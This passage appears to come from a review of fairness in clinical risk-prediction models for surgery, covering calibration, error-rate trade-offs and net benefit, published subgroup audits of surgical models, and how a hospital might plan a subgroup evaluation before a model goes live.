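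Changing the threshold cannot solve the problem, because a similar conflict exists for the predicted risks themselves. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that patients who have the event get the same average score in both groups, and that patients who do not have it get the same average score in both groups.

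A little algebra shows why. Let x be the average score of patients who have the event and y the average score of those who don't. If the score is calibrated, the average over the whole group equals the base rate, so p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to:

y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is 1/9 in group A and 1/4 in group B. If x is 0.5 in both groups, y has to be about 0.06 in group A and 0.125 in group B, so healthy patients in group B get scores about twice as high, on average, as healthy patients in group A. Both averages can match across the groups only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.

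Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The conflict can be small when base rates are close. If group B's base rate were 11%, the model in the example would have positive predictive values of 47% and 50%, a difference few clinicians would notice. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to explain every gap. The identity shows how large a gap the base rates alone would produce, and any excess needs another explanation. Base rates come from recorded outcomes, so unequal access to care can distort them too.

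### How the AUROC misleads

A developer who reports only the AUROC for each group can miss that a model underestimates one group's risk. For example, suppose three men have true risks of 60%, 50% and 40%, and three women have the same risks. A model gives the men the correct figures and the women half of them. It ranks the patients correctly within each sex, so the AUROC for each sex does not reveal the error. But if the hospital allocates three free intensive-care beds by score, all three go to men, including the man with a 40% risk, while the woman with a 60% risk stays on the ward.

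One measure that Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) used in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* is ranking between groups, which is the probability that a patient from one group who has the event gets a higher risk score than a patient from another group who does not. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) extended this measure to models that predict how soon an event will happen. They proved that the usual overall measure of ranking for such models is a weighted average over all pairs of groups, so a good average can hide poor ranking for one pair.

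A low AUROC in one group can also suggest a problem where there is none, because patients with similar risks are harder to rank. Pfohl and colleagues' model of 30-day readmission at Stanford had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. Yet on average it overestimated risk by less than one percentage point in each group, which is a small error, though not trivial when only 5.8% of the Black patients were readmitted. The test set was a random tenth of the data, so it included only about 45 readmissions among Black patients, and the gap between 0.66 and 0.71 could be due to chance.

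### Net benefit at the point where care changes

None of these measures takes account of how much a missed complication matters compared with a false alarm. Net benefit does. It starts from the threshold t, the risk at which treatment begins to do more good than harm:

net benefit = TP / N − [t / (1 − t)] · FP / N

If clinicians think treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 20% or more, then t / (1 − t) is 1/4, and they accept four needless treatments for each patient treated in time. In the example, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is 80 − 90/4 = 57.5 in group A and 160 − 80/4 = 140 in group B. The model is worth using in both groups, because flagging nobody would give a net benefit of zero in each, and flagging everybody would give −125 in group A and zero in group B.

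It would be wrong to conclude that the model favours group B because 140 is more than 57.5. Group B has more complications to catch. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, trace the problem to a term for the base rate that the usual formula omits. The omission is harmless when comparing two models in the same patients but not when comparing two groups. They put the term back:

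subgroup net benefit = (1 − p) + λ · net benefit

Here λ is the benefit of treating a patient who would have the event, as a fraction of the benefit of never having been at risk. The researchers suggest using the treatment's relative risk reduction. A score of 1 means the group is free of the problem, and 0 means everyone has the event and nobody gets treatment. If treatment prevents half of the complications, the model raises group A's score from 0.90 to about 0.93 and group B's from 0.80 to 0.87. Group B is still worse off, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.06.

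The team tried this on a diabetes model in 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. The model selected people for a lifestyle programme at a risk threshold of 15%. Without any programme, the score per 10,000 people was 9,801 for White participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that included ethnicity raised the scores to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48. Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but it did so by harming both groups with unnecessary interventions, so a smaller gap alone does not show that patients are better off.

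### Calibration or equal error rates?

Researchers disagree about which criterion should come first in medicine. The argument for calibration is that if a drug does more good than harm for anyone with a risk above 20%, everyone above that threshold should get it, whatever their group. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* that one threshold is best for all groups when the score is calibrated in each group and errors are equally harmful across them.

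One study examined models that estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, which doctors use to decide whether to prescribe statins. In the ordinary model, sensitivity and the false-positive rate were both highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, in line with how often each group had heart attacks and strokes. To equalise those rates by moving the thresholds, doctors would have to give statins to some Asian patients whose risk is too low to justify them, or withhold them from some Black patients who would benefit.

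In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) asked what the best possible model would look like under six simple patterns of difference between groups. If the model can use group membership, its scores mean the same thing in every group under all six patterns, but equal error rates are not guaranteed under any of them. Error rates are sure to match only when the model ignores group membership, the groups differ only in how common the condition is, and patients with the condition look alike in both groups. The scores then no longer mean the same thing in each group. Unequal sensitivity therefore does not prove that the developers did a poor job.

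In the 2020 study, Pfohl and colleagues examined how imposing parity affects a model's performance. They trained models on three databases, the largest covering about 8 million insured Americans, and added a penalty during training for differences between groups. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute. With few exceptions, stronger penalties for violating equalised odds or equal opportunity made the model worse for every group, and they generally worsened calibration too. Penalties aimed at statistical parity had more mixed effects, and one raised the AUROC for readmission in Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. The researchers note that their method may exaggerate the loss of performance compared with other ways of imposing parity.

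In the statin study, strong penalties for unequal error rates pushed everyone's predicted risk towards the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones, and net benefit fell in every group. Most of the loss came from doctors treating at the wrong level of risk, and adjusting the thresholds recovered much of it. Mild penalties reduced net benefit little or not at all, and calibration improved slightly. The evidence is therefore against forcing error rates to be equal, but it does not show that considering error rates at all makes care worse.

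Drawing on John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, Wang and colleagues argue instead that when care is scarce, patients with similar needs should have similar chances of being correctly prioritised. This depends on how the model ranks patients, and calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking. Suppose a model gives every patient their group's average risk, which is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. The model is perfectly calibrated, but every free bed goes to group B, leaving none for the sickest patients in group A. The statin study similarly acknowledges that a shared threshold can mislead when the model leaves out real differences between patients.

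Neher and Wolfson (2026) still focus on calibration in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, though they accept that the right measure depends on the clinical use. The argument for calibration and net benefit is stronger when there is enough treatment for everyone above the threshold and the outcome is recorded equally well in every group. The statin study assumes both. Under these conditions, a gap in sensitivity is a reason to investigate, because the model may lack a test result that would help it recognise illness in one group, but closing the gap is a poor target for training. When beds run out, the first assumption fails and Wang and colleagues' objection becomes persuasive. When the outcome label is wrong, neither side's measures are reliable, because calibration, net benefit, error rates and ranking all depend on the recorded outcome.

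### Two decisions

A 72-year-old deciding whether to have part of her bowel removed needs an accurate estimate of her risk. Sensitivity and positive predictive value have no direct bearing on her choice, because the model gives her a risk estimate without flagging her as high-risk. The hospital should check calibration among patients like her, especially in the range of risks where people change their minds about surgery.

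The predicted risk must also be specific to the patient. A calculator that gave every patient the average risk for their age group would be calibrated but nearly useless, so the hospital should also check how well it separates high-risk from low-risk patients within that group and for that operation. Patients accept different levels of risk, so no single threshold is right for all of them. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds in such cases, which shows whether the calculator helps both cautious patients and those willing to accept more risk.

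Patients compete for intensive-care beds, so the hospital should measure sensitivity in each group at the cut-off imposed by the number of beds, which on a busy night may be far above the ideal threshold. It should also check how the model ranks patients from different groups against each other, since that would have exposed the model that halved the women's risks. It also needs to know whether the patients at highest risk are the ones a bed would help most. Some may be too ill to benefit, in which case even a perfect ranking by risk would give beds to the wrong patients.

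Limited capacity can force a trade-off between total benefit and benefit to the worst-off group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues measured this trade-off for lung-cancer screening, with enough scans for only 3% of people. They compared the efficient ways of setting separate thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. The choice between these options changed the most deprived group's benefit score by as much as 4.2 per 10,000 people, but the whole population's by no more than 0.8. Favouring the most deprived group therefore reduced total benefit only slightly. The reduction could be larger for intensive-care beds, where a patient who loses a place may die within days, so a hospital would need to work out the trade-off for its own patients.

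## What have studies of surgical and anaesthetic models found?

Researchers have built more than a hundred machine-learning models for surgical patients, but they seldom publish results for separate groups. Maheta, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trustworthiness in the Perioperative Period for Patients with Serious Illness*, reviewed 81 studies published up to July 2024, 80 of them about patients with cancer. Only two explicitly addressed racial or ethnic disparities. In 16, the researchers acknowledged that their patients lacked diversity. In heart surgery, Magouliotis and colleagues report that developers rarely check calibration within subgroups. Ahmed describes a 2026 model that predicts wound infection after major abdominal surgery, with an AUROC of 0.934. Its developers did not compare racial or ethnic groups.

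Existing audits give mixed results. Some models miss more complications in women, some make more errors in particular racial or income groups, and many comparisons show no gap between groups.

### Death, kidney injury and pneumonia

*(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models* (Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues, 2020) used the records of 52,499 adults who had surgery with a breathing tube at a St Louis hospital between 2012 and 2016. The researchers trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, to predict death within 30 days and acute kidney injury from information available before the operation. They compared error rates between women and men and between Black and White patients.

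All five models missed a markedly larger share of kidney injuries in women than in men, and raised fewer false alarms in women. Kidney injury occurred in 4.8% of women and 7.8% of men, and flagged patients of either sex were about equally likely to have it. Chouldechova's identity implies that at least one error rate must then differ between the sexes, but not that the models must miss a larger share of cases in women. Death was also rarer in women (2.7% against 4.2%), yet the models missed equal shares of deaths in both sexes and raised fewer false alarms in women. The difference in base rates therefore doesn't fully explain why the kidney models miss a larger share of injuries in women.

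Tripathi and colleagues ran several tests to find the cause of the gap. It remained when they retrained the models without sex as an input and when they reversed every patient's recorded sex. Matching women to men with similar records changed the gaps a great deal, but in no consistent direction. That test left out the 69% of women who had no match, many of whom had gynaecological or breast operations, which men rarely or never have. The researchers suspect that the data lack something important. The records contained little social or economic information, and the risk factors that clinics ask about come largely from research on White men.

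The outcome label may also contribute. Kidney injury was defined as a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, of at least 0.3 mg/dL or at least 50% within 48 hours. Women tend to start with lower creatinine because they have less muscle. A rise of 0.3 mg/dL is therefore a larger proportional change for them, so some women may need to lose more of their kidney function than men to meet this definition.

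Differences by race were smaller. The kidney models performed about equally well in Black and White patients. The death models missed equal shares of deaths in both groups, but a larger share of their flags were false alarms in Black patients, among whom death was somewhat rarer (2.7% against 3.4%). Reducing the number of White patients in the training data to match the number of Black patients did not reliably narrow the differences. It lowered the share of cases missed in Black patients but raised it in White patients. Training a separate model for each group helped somewhat.

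The team also compared miss rates for death within bands of the grade that anaesthetists give each patient's general health before surgery. Although the rates were equal overall, among patients with a systemic disease that was not an immediate threat to life, all five models missed a larger share of deaths in Black patients than in White patients. This is a result from one band among several, so it needs confirmation in other data. It is important because a warning could matter for these patients, whereas the healthiest almost never die and clinicians already know that the sickest might.

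Error rates also don't measure how much a model adds to what a clinician can see at a glance. Tripathi and colleagues compared their full models with basic ones that used only the type of operation, age, sex and race. When predicting kidney injury, the full model improved on the basic one by an amount that depended heavily on a patient's race and less on sex, the opposite of the pattern in the error rates. When predicting death, the full model did worse than the basic one for some patients having chest surgery.

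Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations on American veterans between 2013 and 2023. They built random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. The predictors closely followed those of the American College of Surgeons' calculator and excluded race. They trained the models on operations from 2013 and tested them first on a fifth of that year's operations. The table gives the differences between groups in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

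| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, women minus men | 8.6 (−22.5 to 21.5) | −13.8 (−22.2 to −7.3) | −17.9 (−34.4 to −1.4) |
| Specificity, women minus men | 12.5 (11.2 to 13.8) | 11.4 (9.7 to 13.1) | 9.3 (8.1 to 10.5) |
| Sensitivity, Black minus White | 5.4 (−5.1 to 15.6) | 2.0 (−2.4 to 6.1) | 3.4 (−5.2 to 11.4) |
| Specificity, Black minus White | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.1) | −0.8 (−2.2 to 0.6) | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.3) |

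Like the kidney models in St Louis, the readmission and pneumonia models missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms in women than in men. Davis and colleagues expected some of these gaps because all three outcomes were rarer in women and they used one threshold for everyone. They found no clear difference between the sexes in AUROC or calibration. The models' accuracy, the share of all patients they classified correctly, was 9 to 13 points higher in women. Most patients never have the complication, so accuracy mainly reflects how often a model leaves healthy patients unflagged. A hospital that compared only accuracy would conclude that the pneumonia model worked better for women, although it missed more of their pneumonias.

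Even this very large study included too few women to establish whether the model was as well calibrated for them as for men. Women had 7.6% of the operations in 2013, so the test set included about 2,600 operations on women and probably fewer than 30 deaths among them. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.34 lower in women than in men, which would mean the model substantially overestimated women's risk of dying. But the confidence interval ran from 0.67 lower to 0.09 higher, so the result is compatible with either equal calibration or a very large error.

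The evidence on race is more reassuring. None of the three models was clearly less sensitive in Black patients than in White patients, and for readmission the interval rules out a deficit of more than about 2.4 percentage points. Where specificity differed, the models raised slightly fewer false alarms in Black patients. This is good evidence that a surgical model can work about as well in both groups when it is built, at least among veterans in the same health system.

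Over the next ten years, the pneumonia model's specificity fell in both racial groups but faster in Black patients, and the gaps in accuracy between women and men widened in all three models. The calibration gap between the sexes narrowed in the pneumonia model, but only because its predictions became less accurate for men. Davis and colleagues also tested an automatic procedure that adjusted a model whenever its overall calibration worsened. In the readmission model, this returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to nearly its original size. In the pneumonia model, it did not change the accuracy gap, and it improved calibration more for men, who had 91% of the operations.

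### Readmission and recurrence after cancer surgery

In a study of colorectal cancer surgery, the four-fifths ratio and the error rates led to different conclusions about fairness. Lucas, Schootman and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer*, used the American College of Surgeons' registry to predict readmission within 30 days for 112,077 patients who had surgery between 2012 and 2020. Of these patients, 67.2% were White, 9.2% were Black and 5.6% were recorded as "other". The registry had no record of race for the remaining 18%. The team compared logistic regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network).

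AUROC, false-positive rates and false-negative rates differed significantly between the racial groups in all four models. Some models raised more false alarms in Black patients than in White patients. Patients in the "other" category had the fewest false alarms in every model, but three of the four models missed a larger share of readmissions among them than among Black patients. The comparison between Black and White patients nevertheless passed the four-fifths test, and only the "other" category failed it. According to Ahmed, the neural network came closest to treating the groups alike.

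The failure in the "other" category is hard to interpret. The category combines several populations and may include patients whose race the hospital recorded wrongly. A model that gives a group lower scores will raise fewer false alarms in that group and miss more readmissions, as happened here. If those patients return to hospital less often, the lower scores are correct. A calibration check in each group would have helped to show whether they are, but the study's fairness measures covered only ranking, error rates and the share of patients flagged. Even that check would have relied on recorded readmissions, which depend partly on whether patients can get to a hospital.

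The missing data are a larger concern. Roughly 20,000 patients had no recorded race, about twice the number of Black patients, so complete records could change the comparison between Black and White patients. Because the study is large, even differences too small to matter to patients can be statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues conclude only that such models may perform unequally and could lead to unequal care if hospitals used them to direct it.

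A smaller study by Khor and colleagues (2023), *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, assessed calibration among other measures. Their models predict whether colorectal cancer will return after surgery, which could help doctors decide how closely to follow a patient. The data came from 4,230 patients treated by a Californian health system between 2008 and 2013. About 53% were White, 22% Hispanic, 13% Black and 12% Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, according to Healio's *Omitting impact of race ethnicity results in less accurate cancer risk prediction* (2023).

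When the researchers left race and ethnicity out of the model, calibration was worse for minority patients than for White patients. MDedge's *Should race and ethnicity be used in CRC recurrence risk algorithms?* reports that the model also missed 12% of recurrences in Hispanic patients and 3% in White patients. With race and ethnicity included, it missed 9% and 8%. The gap shrank from nine points to one, mainly because the model missed more recurrences in White patients, though it also missed fewer in Hispanic patients. Calibration and ranking also became fairer, so including race and ethnicity did more than shift errors from one group to another. Fitting a separate model for each group brought no further benefit, probably because the groups were too small.

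Khor and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those from the study of veterans. Both teams left race out as a predictor, but only Khor and colleagues found worse calibration in minority patients. The studies differ in outcome, population and follow-up, so both may be right. Together they are a reason to test each model separately, whether or not it uses race.

Inspecting what a model has learned cannot replace testing its accuracy across patient groups. Ahmed describes a neural network that Hopkins and colleagues trained to predict infection after spinal fusion in 4,046 patients. The model's weights linked being White to a lower risk of infection. This might reflect differences in the quality of care, but it does not show whether the predictions were less accurate for any group.

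Developers of other cancer models tried to remove gaps between patient groups, but some gaps remained. *Development and fairness assessment of machine learning models for predicting 30-day readmission* (Khosla, Ganiyani and colleagues, 2025) and *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* report this for lung cancer surgery and bladder removal, respectively. In spinal surgery, *Developing Fairness-Aware Task Decomposition to Improve Equity in Post-Spinal Fusion Complication Prediction* (2025) compared groups by gender and age but not by race.

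### Pain on the day after surgery

*Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* (Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues, 2023) covers more patient characteristics than the other audits. The study included 14,263 adults who had orthopaedic surgery at the University of Florida's hospital between 2011 and 2019. A gradient-boosting model predicted whether a patient's average pain score on the day after surgery would be above 4 out of 10, as it was for 61% of patients. A hospital could use such a prediction to offer a nerve block to patients whose operation would not normally qualify them for one.

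The model's AUROC was 0.71. The researchers compared its performance by age, sex, race, language, health literacy, insurance type and neighbourhood deprivation. For each characteristic, they chose a reference group, such as patients under 40 or White patients, and divided every other group's result by the reference group's. They did this for sensitivity, the false-positive rate, positive predictive value, accuracy and the share of patients flagged. They counted any ratio below 0.8 or above 1.25 as bias.

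By this rule the model was biased by age, race, deprivation and insurance, but not by sex, language or health literacy. Multiplying the published ratios by the reference group's results gives approximate rates for each group:

| Group | Had high pain | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 to 64 | 71% | 98% | 92% |
| 65 and over | 46% | 52% | 29% |
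| White | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Non-White | 68% | 90% | 68% |
| Least deprived third of neighbourhoods | 53% | 69% | 39% |
| Most deprived third | 68% | 91% | 69% |
| Private insurance | 61% | 87% | 66% |
| Medicaid, other public cover or none | 82% | 99% | 96% |
| Medicare (mainly people over 65) | 51% | 64% | 33% |
| Men | 61% | 83% | 51% |
| Women | 61% | 81% | 54% |

The model flagged every patient under 40, including the 19% who had little pain, so it could not help decide which of them needed a block. It missed nearly half of the patients over 65 who had high pain, almost 1,500 people. A shortage of training data cannot explain why sensitivity was so much lower in older patients, because they were the largest age group in the data and patients under 40 were the smallest.

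The table suggests a different explanation. In groups where high pain was more common, the model flagged more people, both rightly and wrongly. Men and women had nearly the same rates of high pain and of model error. The model relied most on age and then on insurance, and its other predictors were too weak to identify the young patients who would be comfortable. A single cut-off therefore flagged almost everyone in a high-pain group. Separate cut-offs could change who is flagged, but the model would need better predictors to distinguish between patients of the same age.

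Patients from the most deprived areas in this study were more likely to get a flag than patients from the least deprived areas, both when they needed one and when they did not. This "bias" can help or harm them, depending on how staff use the flag. If a flag leads to the offer of a nerve block, the extra correct flags help these patients, but the extra false ones expose some of them to an unnecessary procedure. If a flag instead led staff to expect complaints and discount them, both differences could do harm.

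The pain scores limit what the study can establish. Nurses recorded them after treatment, in a hospital that regularly used nerve blocks, so a low score could mean that an operation caused little pain or that a block worked well. If staff gave blocks more readily to some groups, the scores are a biased label, and none of the five fairness measures can detect that bias.

The finding of no bias by language is weaker than it looks. Only about 230 patients did not speak English, and 120 of them had high pain. The model missed about 25% of these 120, compared with 18% of the English speakers with high pain. The ratio between the two groups is 0.91 for the share of patients caught, which passes, but about 1.4 for the share missed, which fails. The difference is about nine patients and could be due to chance. Davoudi and colleagues say that medicine needs a more suitable limit than 0.8.

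The researchers also looked at pairs of characteristics. The model's results were worse for women who did not speak English, a group of only about 120, than for English-speaking men, although it passed the fairness tests for sex and language separately. In other pairs, the gaps partly cancelled out. The model flagged a larger share of patients from deprived areas and a smaller share of patients with Medicare, so it could appear fair to patients in both groups even though it failed on each characteristic.

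The team then tried reweighing, which gives some patients more influence during training so that the model does not learn to associate a group with an outcome. Reweighing by race made the model fairer by race. Reweighing by deprivation reduced the gaps by deprivation but made the model less fair by race. The original model had passed on language, with a sensitivity ratio of 0.91 for the 230 patients who did not speak English. Reweighing by language, which was meant to help these patients, raised the ratio to 1.35. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so this ratio implies that the model became worse for the 14,000 English speakers, catching at most 74% of those with high pain, down from 82%.

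### Blood-pressure alarms and videos of surgeons

Developers of models that predict low blood pressure during surgery have concentrated on overall performance. *Dynamic machine-learning model for early prediction of intraoperative hypotension* (2026) describes a model trained and tested on 702 patients and then tested on 248 others. The abstract lists ranking, calibration and net benefit among the tests, but no comparison between groups of patients. A test on 248 people could detect only large differences between men and women, and would provide almost no information about a minority making up 5% of them.

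This lack of results by patient group matters because anaesthetists already widely use one such product, the Hypotension Prediction Index. It has not been proven to benefit patients overall, so if it were less accurate for one group, that group would not necessarily have worse outcomes. But false alarms could still lead to more unnecessary treatment in one group than in another.

Models that assess surgeons from videos of their operations raise the same issue for staff. *Quantification of Robotic Surgeries with Vision-Based Deep Learning* (2022) presents a system that recognises the stages of a robotic operation, classifies the surgeon's movements and rates the surgeon's skill. Its recognition of stages and movements generalised across surgeons and hospitals. Its developers still planned to study bias against particular groups of surgeons. They also warned that human raters disagree about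 skill, and that a surgeon's preferences and a patient's anatomy affect how an operation looks. If raters mark down one group of surgeons, a model trained on their ratings will do so too.

### How far to trust the gaps

Each of these audits makes many comparisons, so some gaps will appear by chance. The pain study reports 50 ratios for single characteristics and judges them against a fixed range, without testing whether chance could explain them. Davis and colleagues list 54 differences between groups at the start of their study. Even if the models treated everyone equally, about three of the 95% intervals for these differences would exclude zero. Sixteen did, and 12 of those were for differences between women and men. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the pattern by sex, but it could more easily explain the four small differences by race.

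Models with one threshold for everyone missed more kidney injuries, readmissions and pneumonias in women than in men. This finding deserves the most weight because two teams reached it using separate data, different outcomes and several kinds of model. It does not hold for every outcome, since the St Louis models missed equal shares of deaths in both sexes and the pain model had almost no gap. For race, the direction of the gaps changes with the outcome and the measure, so these studies do not support a general claim that surgical models underestimate risk in Black patients. They also do not establish that the models are fair to smaller groups. The St Louis and veterans studies compared only Black and White patients because the other groups were too small.

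Published audits may also exaggerate how common gaps are. Ahmed cites a review of machine learning across medicine in which 67% of the studies that looked for racial bias reported finding it. Researchers may choose to audit models they already suspect, and journals may prefer papers that report a problem. The studies in that review also used fairness measures inconsistently, so a different measure might have changed some conclusions.

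Many of these models are too poorly tested to support firm conclusions about any patient group. *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine* (Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 103 machine-learning studies, and Ahmed cites it as evidence that external validation is scarce. About 90% of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the research could have distorted the results. Only one study was randomised, and it had 68 patients.

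Some of those flaws would still undermine a fairness check. Many studies did not clearly state which patients they had included, so readers could not tell which groups the results covered. Many had too few complications for the number of predictors, or did not make the number clear. A model trained on too few complications tends to pick up accidental patterns, and the problem is worst in groups that contribute only a handful of cases. Studies often did not describe calibration either. Arina and colleagues excluded tools based only on logistic regression, so their figures do not apply to scores such as EuroSCORE II.

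The five most detailed audits, on kidney injury and death, complications among veterans, readmission after colorectal surgery, cancer recurrence, and pain, all used data from American patients. Of the 81 studies that Maheta and colleagues reviewed, 35 came from China and nine from the United States. American categories of race and insurance would be little use in auditing a model in a Chinese hospital, where other divisions, such as rural and urban, may matter more. A good result among American veterans would not carry over to that hospital either, because the patients, records and access to care are different.

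All five audits also used past records, so none observed a patient who received worse care because of a model's error. Ahmed likewise concludes that direct evidence of harm is limited. A model's failure to predict a kidney injury would harm a patient only if clinicians relied on the model, a flag would have changed what they did, and that change would have protected the kidneys. The audits show only that some models would give one group fewer correct warnings, and they do not estimate how many patients unequal predictions have injured.

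## What should a subgroup evaluation contain before a model goes live?

Suppose a hospital that performs 10,000 operations a year is considering a model that predicts pneumonia after surgery. Patients whom the model flags will get extra visits from a physiotherapist, who teaches them breathing exercises and helps them out of bed early. About 2% of the hospital's surgical patients, or 200 a year, develop pneumonia. A researcher could measure the gaps between groups and stop there, but the hospital has to decide whether to switch the model on. If staff choose the groups and the acceptable gaps after seeing the results, they can justify almost any decision. A sound evaluation therefore runs in roughly this order:

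1. State the decision that the model will inform and the risk at which staff will act.
2. Test whether the outcome label means the same thing in every group.
3. Choose the groups and give a reason for each.
4. Check how staff recorded group membership and how often they left it blank.
5. Count the events in each group and set limits for action.
6. Measure calibration, sensitivity, false positives and net benefit in each group, with confidence intervals.
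7. Run the model silently on local patients.
8. Record the decision and who made it.
9. Plan the monitoring.

### The decision and the outcome label

The hospital first writes down who will see a flag, when they will see it and what they will do. In the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to describe a model's purpose and users in much the same way. The hospital also needs a threshold. If its clinicians think extra physiotherapy is worthwhile at a pneumonia risk of 5% or more, they accept 19 needless courses for each patient who would otherwise have developed pneumonia. If the physiotherapists can see only 1,000 patients a year, the hospital may need a higher threshold, and it should test the model at that one.

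A 5% threshold makes sense only if predicted risks match actual risks. Because pneumonia is rare, the developers may have trained the model on data with an artificially increased share of pneumonia patients. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) warns that this makes predicted risks too high. The hospital should ask whether the developers recalibrated the model afterwards.

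The evaluation should next check whether the label is equally accurate in each group. Suppose the hospital counts a patient as having pneumonia if a doctor entered the diagnosis code. Doctors usually want a chest X-ray first, so if they order fewer X-rays for one group, that group will have fewer recorded cases even if pneumonia is just as common in it. To test for this, clinicians who cannot see the model's score can review records from each group. A random sample would contain mostly patients who were never ill, so the reviewers will learn more from patients who had a fever and antibiotics but no pneumonia code. If a third of these patients in one group turn out to have had pneumonia, against a tenth in another, the hospital should correct the label before it measures anything else.

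Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should report whether they assessed the outcome consistently across sociodemographic groups. If the assessment takes judgement, as with pain, they should also report the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. Another item concerns treatment given between the prediction and the outcome. If physiotherapists already visit some of the hospital's patients and prevent a pneumonia that the model predicted, the prediction will look like a false alarm. The hospital should therefore compare how often each group already gets these visits.

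### Choosing the groups

Researchers mostly compare patients by sex, race and age. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 67% compared patients by sex, 64% by race or ethnicity and 36% by age, but only 8% by insurance and 7% by income. One study compared patients by handedness. The review's list does not include language or disability.

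The hospital should be able to say how the model might fail each group it chooses. For the pneumonia model, the reasons could be these:

- **Age and sex:** pneumonia is more common in some of these groups than in others, and the veterans' pneumonia model missed more cases in women.
- **Ethnicity:** the model uses oxygen saturation, which oximeters overestimate in patients with darker skin.
- **Language:** a patient who speaks little English may not tell the nurse about a new cough, so the notes contain less for the model to use.
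- **Disability:** a muscle disease can weaken a patient's cough, and the training data may include few such patients.
- **Insurance or deprivation:** patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record.

Staff and patients can suggest groups that a data team would miss. Mahamadou and colleagues studied interviews about three predictive tools at Stanford's hospitals, one of which selects patients for extra support after discharge by their risk of readmission. The interviewers asked patients, clinicians and developers whether any groups were more likely to be harmed. Their answers included 11 groups thought to be at risk, four of them for the readmission tool. Most were defined by clinical or socioeconomic circumstances. The interviews do not show that the tools perform worse for these groups, but an auditor can use the answers to choose which groups to test.

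Combinations of characteristics matter too, as with the women who did not speak English in the pain study. But two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, and 200 pneumonias a year would give each an average of five. If the hospital tested all 40 at the usual 95% level, about two would show a gap by chance even if the model treated everyone equally. It is better to name a few combinations in advance, with reasons, and to treat gaps in any others as findings to check in new data.

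The group definitions also need justifying. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an analysis that found 14 different racial classifications in 60 papers on algorithmic fairness, and other work suggesting that small changes in definition can double a measured disparity. Some divisions, such as caste in South Asia, matter in some countries but not in others.

### Blank and unreliable records

An ethnicity field may contain the patient's own answer or a clerk's guess. Staff may fill in a language field only when someone books an interpreter, and there may be no disability field. The hospital should find out how staff collected the data in each field, compare a sample of records with what patients report, and count the missing entries.

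A subgroup evaluation should include patients whose race is not recorded, because such gaps are rarely random. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict death within 30 days of admission to intensive care. It was not a surgical model, but some of the patients were in surgical units. They tested it on 9,806 patients at a Boston hospital, 1,826 of whom had their race recorded as "other" or "unknown". In this group 16.7% died, compared with 10.6% of all patients, possibly because staff cannot ask patients who arrive unconscious about their race. Excluding this group from an audit would have removed 19% of the patients and 29% of the deaths.

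The hospital should report patients with no recorded ethnicity as a separate group. It can then recalculate each gap between ethnic groups under different assumptions about these patients' ethnicity. If a gap disappears when half of them are assumed to belong to one ethnic group, the audit has not established that the gap exists.

### How many patients it takes

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the complication, so they determine how large a study needs to be. If s is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error, the number of events needed for a 95% confidence interval is:

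events = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five points, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 pneumonias in the group. At a rate of 2%, that means about 12,300 patients. Other aims need different numbers:

| Aim | Pneumonias needed | Patients needed at a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points | 62 in the group | 3,100 |
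| Estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points | 246 in the group | 12,300 |
| Estimate the ratio of actual to predicted pneumonias to within about 20% | about 100 in the group | about 5,000 |
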